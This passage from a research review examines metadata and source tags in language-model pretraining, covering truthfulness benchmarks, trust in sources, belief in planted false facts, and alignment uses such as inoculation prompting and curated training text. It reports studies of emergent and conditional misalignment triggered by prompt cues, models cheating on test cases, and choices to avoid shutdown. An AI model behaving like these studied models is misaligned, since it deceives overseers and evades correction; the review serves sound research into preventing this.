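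The quality probe sorted 15,000 documents into three levels, and the models trained with URLs and with fine quality scores did best. No kind of tag stood out when the probe sorted 20,000 documents into 20 topics. The ordinary model was the least accurate on all three tasks in the middle layer the researchers compared.

These quality levels are FineWeb-Edu's scores for educational value, so a clear, well-organized page that contains a false claim could score highly. The probes are therefore evidence that URLs help a model represent who wrote a text and how instructive it is, but they don't show whether the model can recognise an unreliable source.

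### Truthfulness scores

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, is the closest thing to a truthfulness test in this literature. Tags raised the score in MeCo's main experiment, but not at other model sizes.

| Parameters | Corpus | Ordinary | MeCo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 | −1.3 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 | +3.3 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 | −1.7 |
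| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 | +7.5 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 | +2.2 |

All three gains are in models with 1.6 billion parameters. If two models disagree on 10% to 20% of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.6 points. The losses at other sizes could therefore be chance, but the gain on C4 almost certainly isn't. C4 is the lowest-quality corpus of the three, so source labels may have helped the model discount bad pages there. That explanation would be more convincing if larger models also gained, since they have more capacity to learn which sites are reliable.

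Weaker training can also raise the score, as it did for the model trained only on tagged text, which scored 41.0%. MeCo sees little untagged text, so it may repeat fewer misconceptions only because it predicts untagged text less well. If so, longer cooldowns should have lowered the score, but it was 38.5% after a 10% cooldown, 39.0% after 20% and 39.2% after 30%.

KoCo's models trained from scratch show how unreliable TruthfulQA is for small models. After 8 billion tokens, the 300-million-parameter model scored 48.3% with labels and 43.4% without, while the 600-million-parameter model scored 43.5% with labels and 49.6% without. The smaller model's entire gain in average benchmark score came from TruthfulQA. After three times as much text, it scored 39.5% with labels and 41.6% without. The version without labels had scored 50.7% after only 0.8 billion tokens, when it could do little else,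 probably because a barely trained model hasn't learned the misconceptions it would otherwise repeat.

Li and colleagues also put different tags before the TruthfulQA questions, using the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

| Source in the tag | Content and stability | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Personal (x.com) | Opinion, ephemeral | 34.8 |
| Community (4chan.org) | Opinion, ephemeral | 35.1 |
| Community (reddit.com) | Discussion, ephemeral | 35.4 |
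| No tag | | 36.6 |
| Official documentation | Instructional, long-term | 37.9 |
| Official FAQ | Instructional, long-term | 40.4 |

The order is what one would expect from a model that had learned which sources are reliable, and Li and colleagues conclude that users can suppress false output by naming a trustworthy source. But most of the steps are small. Only the FAQ tag raised the score by more than two points, and it describes a list of questions with correct answers, which is also the format of the test. Each tag changed the source, content and stability together, so the table can't show how much of the effect comes from the source.

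Li and colleagues also stretch the term by calling this a test of hallucination. Hallucination usually means making up facts, while TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers a correct answer to a popular mistake. Li and colleagues did not measure how often the model made up facts in its own writing. The gain also requires a user to supply the right tag. Without one, the labels had raised the score by only 0.3 points over the starting MeCo model.

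### Learning which source to trust

The clearest experiment on trust is in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). They built a dataset in which a source's reliability could be learned only by comparing documents. They started with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and replaced the names of famous people in the data with random aliases. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" contains a tag ("qwerty"), an alias ("xyz") and a name. The tag is a random string that stands for a source.

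In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases mixed with separate questions and answers about them. The answers always agreed with definitions that had one tag and never with those that had the other. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag said "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, with either tag. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition had the reliable tag. All the new definitions matched the test answers, so the difference could come only from what the model had learned about the tags in the first stage. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different random strings and describe the differences as small but significant.

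This is much closer to what a reliability tag needs to do than Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment, in which the marked facts were worth storing because they recurred. Here the model learned that one source agreed with the rest of its training text and another did not. The tags were random strings, so the model could not judge a source by its name. Random strings also worked as well as real domains in MeCo.

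The unreliable tag didn't fully stop the model from absorbing claims, however. In the first stage, definitions that contradicted the answers made the model slightly less accurate than having no definitions, so it had partly absorbed them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often the tag was right. When it was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true ones from the usually unreliable source. A model that learns to trust a site will also absorb more of its mistakes, and someone who inserted text into a trusted site could exploit this.

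One result remains unexplained. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This would fit an account in which the model mostly learns to discount bad sources, but not a simple one in which it learns to trust good ones. In a version that trained on all the data in one stage, the model did better with the reliable tag.

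The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened with larger batches and effectively vanished when each update used the whole dataset, although overall accuracy also fell. Pretraining batches are very large but cover only a tiny fraction of the corpus, so it is hard to predict whether batch size would weaken the effect there. The experiment used a toy dataset, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues call testing on realistic training data an important next step.

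Probes on the model's activations while it answered a question about an alias could not recover which tag had introduced the alias. The tag therefore seems to matter mainly when the model stores a claim, and the model probably doesn't check the claim's source when recalling it. If pretraining on web text works the same way, users shouldn't expect a model trained with tags to identify which site a remembered claim came from.

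### Documents marked false

Fiction and satire pose a more practical problem, since their claims are false but the model still has to train on them. Developers want the model to learn from a story without treating its events as fact, including when the story is about an AI system that misbehaves.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small test in which the definitions used plain "is" and "isn't" in place of random tags. Direct questions about the name behind an alias showed that the model had absorbed the "is" statements better. Questions about the person's attributes, such as the country where they lived, showed no such difference. The model had not learned from "isn't" to ignore facts about the person named.

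Larger models also absorb false claims from training documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model, on invented documents that presented false claims as true. For each of 24 claims, they used 40,000 of these documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They counted a claim as believed if the model used it in related tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it internally like a true statement.

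Every invented document began with a meaningless tag excluded from the loss, much like the URL in MeCo. Without the tag and the ordinary web pages, the model brought up the claim when answering unrelated questions. The tag therefore probably helped limit when the model mentioned the claim, but it did not stop the model from believing it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when writing software for a smart oven. Telling the model that it had just trained on something false, and asking it to reason from first principles, lowered its belief only slightly.

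The strength of the belief depended on how plausible the claim was. Beliefs in claims whose falsehood is hard to notice, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane, mostly survived scrutiny, but beliefs in obviously false claims did not. The model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

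Slocum and colleagues also fine-tuned on documents that openly marked the claim as false. The markers weakened belief only when the claim was obviously false. Marking a story as fiction might therefore help keep a model from believing in dragons, but do little to keep it from believing an invented but plausible detail about a real city. However, fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about one claim is far more concentrated than anything in ordinary pretraining, and a model may never come to believe a detail that appears in only a few stories.

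Related experiments put the sources in the prompt, where the model can see them as it answers. *The SMeL Test* (2025) had chat models summarise two sources after telling them to ignore the unreliable one. When the sources were Encyclopaedia Britannica and a piece of fan fiction, the fan fiction still influenced 6.7% of summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48.7% of those by OpenAI's o3, as judged by another model. Newer models may do better.

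Training can strengthen a tag's effect on belief, at least toward accepting false claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to get models to accept false statements in a prompt. It tested them on claims that the original Qwen3-8B model rejected without a tag, such as that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. Across three model families, the trained models accepted 74% to 100% of these claims as fact, without attributing them to the prompt. MeCo and KoCo have no comparable reward for treating a tagged source as true or false.

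In a toy setting, a reliability tag changed how much a model absorbed from a source, and a source label can shift a small model's answers when a user supplies it. Neither result shows that a tag keeps false claims out of answers to untagged prompts. There is even less evidence for fiction, because Li and colleagues included a fiction label but never measured its effect on what the model treats as fact. A direct test would plant invented details about real places in stories, pretrain matched models with and without a fiction tag on those stories, and ask both about the places in untagged prompts. The models could be as small as MeCo's, and the planted details would make up a tiny share of the text.

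## Uses for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Tags could help with it in three ways. A developer could keep harmful or misleading text in the training data for the knowledge it contains, but always tag it, so that it has less influence on what the model writes without a tag. The developer could put the tag for trusted text before every prompt once the model is in use. Or the developer could use the best sources for the cooldown, so that the model learns its default behaviour from them.

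Gao and colleagues tested only a small part of this, finding that a Wikipedia URL made their model's output less toxic. Most of the other evidence comes from studies that labelled text by harmfulness instead of source, or changed the text without labelling it.

### Harmful text under a tag

Deleting harmful text from pretraining data may remove knowledge that a model needs. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, cite earlier work in which deleting it left models worse at understanding harmful content and more likely to comply with harmful requests. Developers can tag the text instead, hoping that the model will learn from it without learning to produce harmful text of its own.

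This can work only if harmful documents never appear without their tag. MeCo's cooldown doesn't meet this condition because it is a random sample of the corpus. A developer would have to remove the harmful documents from the cooldown, or from the untagged tenth in EPFL's setup. Even then, the model might continue a hostile opening as the tagged documents did, and only an experiment can show whether it would.

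Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran the early experiment that most later work cites. They trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.32 billion tokens each. A program scored every sentence or line for one of three faults: toxic language, personal information such as phone numbers, or Python code that breaks the standard style rules. In the tagged runs, a marker for "good" or "bad" came before each sentence. Marking sentences worked substantially better than marking whole documents, plausibly because one document can contain both good and bad passages.

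Korbak and colleagues compared tagging with ordinary training, with deleting the worst documents, and with three methods that change how much each sentence counts in training. Tagging gave the best overall trade-off between clean output and general ability, which they measured by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Deletion also produced clean output, but in the tests on personal information and code style it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

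Their tagged models always ran with the good tag in front, however. The results are therefore evidence about trusted tags and don't show whether tagging the bad sentences made the models behave any better without a tag.

In a later method, described in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the model predicts the marker instead of the user supplying it. The method keeps harmful passages in the training data and inserts copies of a special warning token at random positions, amounting to about 5% of the passage's length. Safe text never contains the token. Unlike MeCo's tags, this token stays in the training loss, so the model learns to predict it. During generation, a search program keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, drops those in which the warning token has become a likely next token.

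The 5% rate gives the token's probability a simple meaning. For a model that predicted perfectly,

$$P(\text{warning token next} \mid \text{text}) = 0.05 \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{text})$$

A warning-token probability of 0.04 would mean that the text is 80% likely to come from a harmful passage, and 0.005 would mean 10%. The alarm might become less sensitive over a long answer, however. A 100-token stretch of a harmful training passage has only a 0.6% chance of containing no warning token, so a perfect predictor would treat a long stretch without one as evidence that the text is safe. A real model may not track this so precisely.

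Sam and colleagues tested this marker in models of 1.7 billion parameters, together with two other measures: rewriting harmful pages so that they explain the danger, and adding examples of refusals. They introduced the measures at the start of a 600-billion-token run, or after 20% or 60% of it, and trained only on safe text until then. Other models trained only on safe text throughout. With ordinary sampling, the base models trained only on safe text were the least safe, and those given the measures after 20% or 60% of the run were the safest. The marker's contribution is unclear, since the rewritten pages and the refusals could account for most of the difference.

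### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated prompts in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. In another run, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples and left the French ones unchanged. When prompted without the instruction, that model reliably answered in French. In the proposal to keep harmful text under its tag, harmful text corresponds to the Spanish answers, clean text to the French answers, and the tag to the instruction.

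Tan and colleagues' main result concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may begin to express hostility to humans. They used three datasets that cause this: insecure code, answers that cheat on a test, and answers that express unpopular tastes in art and music. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. When they tested the models without it, the broad misbehaviour had almost disappeared on all three datasets, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They suggest that the sentence makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

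*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper with the same main title, reports similar results on other problems. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming answers that all cheated by handling only the test case in the prompt. When the training prompts asked for such answers, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained on the same answers without the request. Two of the four requests produced a model that programmed better than the original. Unrelated requests worked much worse, and in an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit.

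These experiments used models that already understood the instruction, which limits the analogy with pretraining, because a tag means nothing to a model at the start of pretraining. Tan and colleagues showed that a learned association can sometimes substitute for an instruction the model already understands. After they taught a small Qwen model to associate "You are Bob" with Spanish answers, the sentence worked about as well as an explicit instruction about Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment that associated "You are Alice" with capital letters.

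Fine-tuned models also have an earlier default to return to. When every training answer was in Spanish and in capitals, and the instruction accounted for the Spanish, the model tended to answer in English capitals, which appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data. It had learned English before fine-tuning. A model in pretraining has no earlier default, so the untagged text has to supply one.

The analogy is probably most useful as a warning. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt could easily bring back the suppressed behaviour. Even "You write secure code" could do it, although it asks for the opposite of what the model had trained on. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found with several datasets that the original instruction brought the bad behaviour back, and so did harmless or even opposite instructions of a similar form. Training on the model's own answers,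 or on answers with written reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They point out that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The prompts that brought back the behaviour most strongly were those whose internal activations were closest to those produced by the training instruction. Similarity in activations predicted the effect better than similarity in wording. If tags in pretraining work similarly, harmful text tagged with a forum's address could resurface when a prompt merely resembles that address or the forum's pages. MeCo's response to invented URLs also suggests this, since a model that can generalise from a helpful address can presumably generalise from a harmful one.

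### A trusted tag in every prompt

A developer who runs the model can put a tag before each conversation without showing it to the user. For this to work, the tag must have accompanied the desired quality in the training text, and it must keep influencing the model as the conversation adds other evidence about what kind of text this is.

Korbak and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that this can work. They took 4,096 samples from each model and averaged the scores of a toxicity classifier. The ordinary model averaged 0.0141, and the tagged model, running under the good marker, averaged 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. They also tested hostile prompts, which Gao and colleagues did not. Another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke a bad answer, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. At the end, the tagged model still scored up to ten times better than the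 ordinary one on toxicity and personal information. But every model's score kept getting worse each round with no sign of levelling off, so the marker slowed the attack without stopping it.

Programs can detect all three faults in these experiments, such as insults and phone numbers, from the wording alone. They usually can't detect a false statement that way, so a developer who wants a tag for honesty has to rely on the reputation of the source. The evidence that this works is much weaker. In EPFL's experiment, a medical news site's web address changed the style of the output without making it accurate, and KoCo's best truthfulness score came from a tag that matched the format of the test.

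Larger models might do better, but nobody seems to have tested this on a large model pretrained with tags. Until somebody does, developers should expect a trusted tag to improve what the label measured and little else.

Auditors and users could also read the tags and argue about them, whereas most companies keep secret the reward models that shape their assistants. Rallio (2023) made this argument in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, written for LAION, a non-profit that releases open datasets and models. Rallio proposed putting descriptive tags and a short synopsis before each training text, much as fan fiction sites label their stories. The argument is reasonable, but it only works if the developer publishes the tags, and somebody would still have to audit the model that assigned them.

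The note contains little evidence. LAION fine-tuned existing models of 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters on between 600,000 and 2 million tagged examples, so the experiment wasn't pretraining in the usual sense. Rallio showed one toy example, in which the tags made the same base model act as a helpful or a very unhelpful chatbot, and reported no measurements.

### Written reflections in place of labels

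Comments can give a model more information than a label that only identifies the kind of text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short comments on about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. In each comment, the model judges the preceding text in the first person, using a written list of values that the researchers call a constitution. About half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the rest came from a random sample of harmless ones. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

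In pretraining, a special token before each comment marks the assistant as the speaker. The loss covers the document and the comment but not this token, so the token works much like a masked tag. In post-training, the same token comes before the assistant's replies. The deployed assistant therefore always writes after a tag that, in pretraining, came only before thoughtful comments on other people's text.

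Minder and colleagues found only a small difference between post-training with their special token, which seems like an ideal trusted tag, and post-training with an ordinary chat marker. The content of the post-training examples mattered much more. On a set of moral dilemmas for AI systems, the values from pretraining appeared only if the post-training answers had the same reflective voice as the comments. With standard answers from public datasets, most of the benefit was lost. Writing a trusted tag into the chat format may therefore not be enough to carry it into an assistant.

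One ablation by Minder and colleagues is relevant to whether to keep harmful text in the training data. In a single small run (1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens), they left only the harmful documents out of the loss and still trained on the comments about them. The model followed the constitution hardly better than one trained without comments, so learning to predict the harmful text seems to have been part of what made the comments useful.

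### Text for the cooldown

The remaining proposal is to choose the text for the untagged cooldown carefully. When prompted without a tag, the model would then average over the sources the developer selected instead of the whole web. This can change behaviour only if a short stretch late in training can shift a nearly finished model and the chosen text resembles the prompts the model will get. There appears to be no published MeCo run with a cooldown corpus chosen for safety, so the evidence comes from studies that added text late in training without source tags.

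Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the text about AI in their models' training data. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text, followed by 50 billion tokens in a stage called midtraining. One model had ordinary data, and another had data from which a blocklist had removed most text about AI. The remaining two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

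The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action was always tempting, for example because it would let the AI avoid shutdown. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents had covered the situations in the article-based questions but not those in the textbook-based ones.

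| Pretraining text about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most of it removed | 31 | 22 |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

A model guessing between two options would choose the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary model was close to that, so "misaligned" may be too strong a word for it, but the model with the good examples clearly wasn't guessing. The drop on the textbook questions suggests that it had learned more than a list of answers, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The added documents, all directly about how an AI should choose, came to only 5 billion tokens in the main stage, but they influenced the model's choices more than the roughly 46 billion tokens of ordinary text that the blocklist had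 flagged.

Adding good examples was far more effective than removing bad ones, so a developer choosing cooldown text may gain more by adding text that shows the behaviour they want than by only leaving out the worst sources.

Tice and colleagues also report that adding the documents only in the last 10% of base training captured most of the benefit. MeCo's cooldown is the same length. However, their midtraining stage raised the learning rate again at its start, whereas MeCo's cooldown continues at about a tenth of the peak rate. The same text would therefore probably have less effect on a MeCo model.

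Minder and colleagues found less encouraging results for late training. They compared models that had the comments from the first token with models that had them only in the final stage. The late version repeated the documents as context but left the repeats out of the loss, so both models trained on the same tokens in a different order. On the moral dilemmas, the 3-billion-parameter model with early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with late comments and 18 points less often than the one with none. Late comments therefore didn't help on this test. At the smaller scale, the difference between early and late comments was only about 4 points.

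Late comments did work as well as early ones, or slightly better, against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request.

The two studies tested different things, which may explain why they disagree. The documents used by Tice and colleagues describe AI systems in situations much like those in the test, while the dilemmas in the other study cover situations that the training never addressed. Late text may be able to teach a model how to respond to a familiar kind of question, while general values may need longer to form. I would not put much weight on either number alone, since Minder and colleagues note that their results come from one configuration of data, architecture and random seed.

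A clean cooldown could also hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests for misalignment but misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the code. Mixing the two kinds of text had the same effect. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary prompts, and 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A developer who chose a clean cooldown would have to test the model with prompts that resemble the text left out of the cooldown.

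### Remaining knowledge and faulty labels

Tagging doesn't remove knowledge. A model trained on weapon-making instructions under a warning tag has still been trained on them, and whoever writes the prompt can also supply an unwanted tag. Tan and colleagues likewise distinguish inoculation from methods that remove knowledge. Deletion is better for the small amount of text that is dangerous because of the facts in it. Tagging suits the much larger amount that is offensive, biased or wrong, where the harm comes from the model imitating it and the model benefits from knowing that such text exists.

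The labels will also contain errors, as Minder and colleagues found when they checked theirs. Their classifier rated each document from 0 for safe to 5 for severely harmful, and they treated 3 and above as harmful. A stronger model then checked a sample. Of 975 documents with the highest rating, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% to be harmless. Many of the false alarms were spam, source code or records of who owns a web domain. The researchers had set the threshold low to avoid missing harmful text, but they checked only flagged documents, so their results don't show how much the classifier missed.

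False alarms make the warning tag less informative, while misses leave harmful documents in the untagged text. Suppose that 5% of a corpus is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of it but also flags 10% of the harmless documents. It flags 14% of the corpus, and only about a third of that is harmful. Most of the text that follows the warning tag is then harmless, so the model learns a less precise meaning for the tag. Only 0.6% of the untagged text is harmful. A developer who cares mainly about the model's default behavior can therefore tolerate many false alarms, but they are a problem for one who uses the tag as an alarm or steers the model away from it.

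Source labels such as URLs almost always identify a page's origin correctly, but they don't distinguish reliable pages from unreliable ones on the same site.

Compute is less of an obstacle to labelling than it was for MeCo's model-written topics. Minder and colleagues rated a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens in 579 GPU-hours, scoring repeated documents only once. At that rate, labelling the 160 billion tokens of MeCo's main run would take about 80 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,500 for training the model. Writing comments takes far more compute, which Minder and colleagues estimated at 21,900 GPU-hours for 102 million documents, twice as many documents as they finally used.

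### After post-training

Gao and colleagues did not study post-training, but all three proposals depend on how it affects the model, because hardly anyone deploys a base model. The response to metadata may survive post-training, since MeCo's models still responded to URLs after a cooldown of 16 billion untagged tokens, and Tice and colleagues used only about 4 billion tokens of example conversations in post-training. But post-training concentrates on one format and one speaker, and reinforcement learning changes a model in ways that a cooldown on web text doesn't.

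Pretraining data can still affect a model's behaviour after post-training. Tice and colleagues pretrained four models without tags and gave them all the same post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with good examples. Post-training had narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. The model that had read about AI behaving badly did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which suggests that post-training can more easily correct a behaviour the model has seen clearly.

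Minder and colleagues tested more directly whether knowledge from pretraining survives post-training. They removed every post-training example that cited a given article of their constitution, then asked questions that called for that article. The model with early comments still cited it 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary model never did. The model with early comments must have carried that knowledge over from pretraining.

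The warning token of Sam and colleagues is the closest test of a tag. They tested their models after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and again after fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training. At both stages, the models that had seen the token from the start of pretraining were the safest when the search program used it, so the association between the token and harmful text seems to have survived the tuning. These models had also seen more refusals and rewritten pages, which may explain part of their advantage.

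No comparable test exists for source tags, and StepFun's report on its post-trained model doesn't include one.

Further training can undo much of the benefit of successful post-training. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. On one set of direct harmful requests, the compliance rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. The models with early comments still did better on the constitution and the dilemmas. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data returned every model's compliance to about 2%. To keep tags working, a developer might likewise have to include tagged documents in every later stage of training, which would be easy to test.
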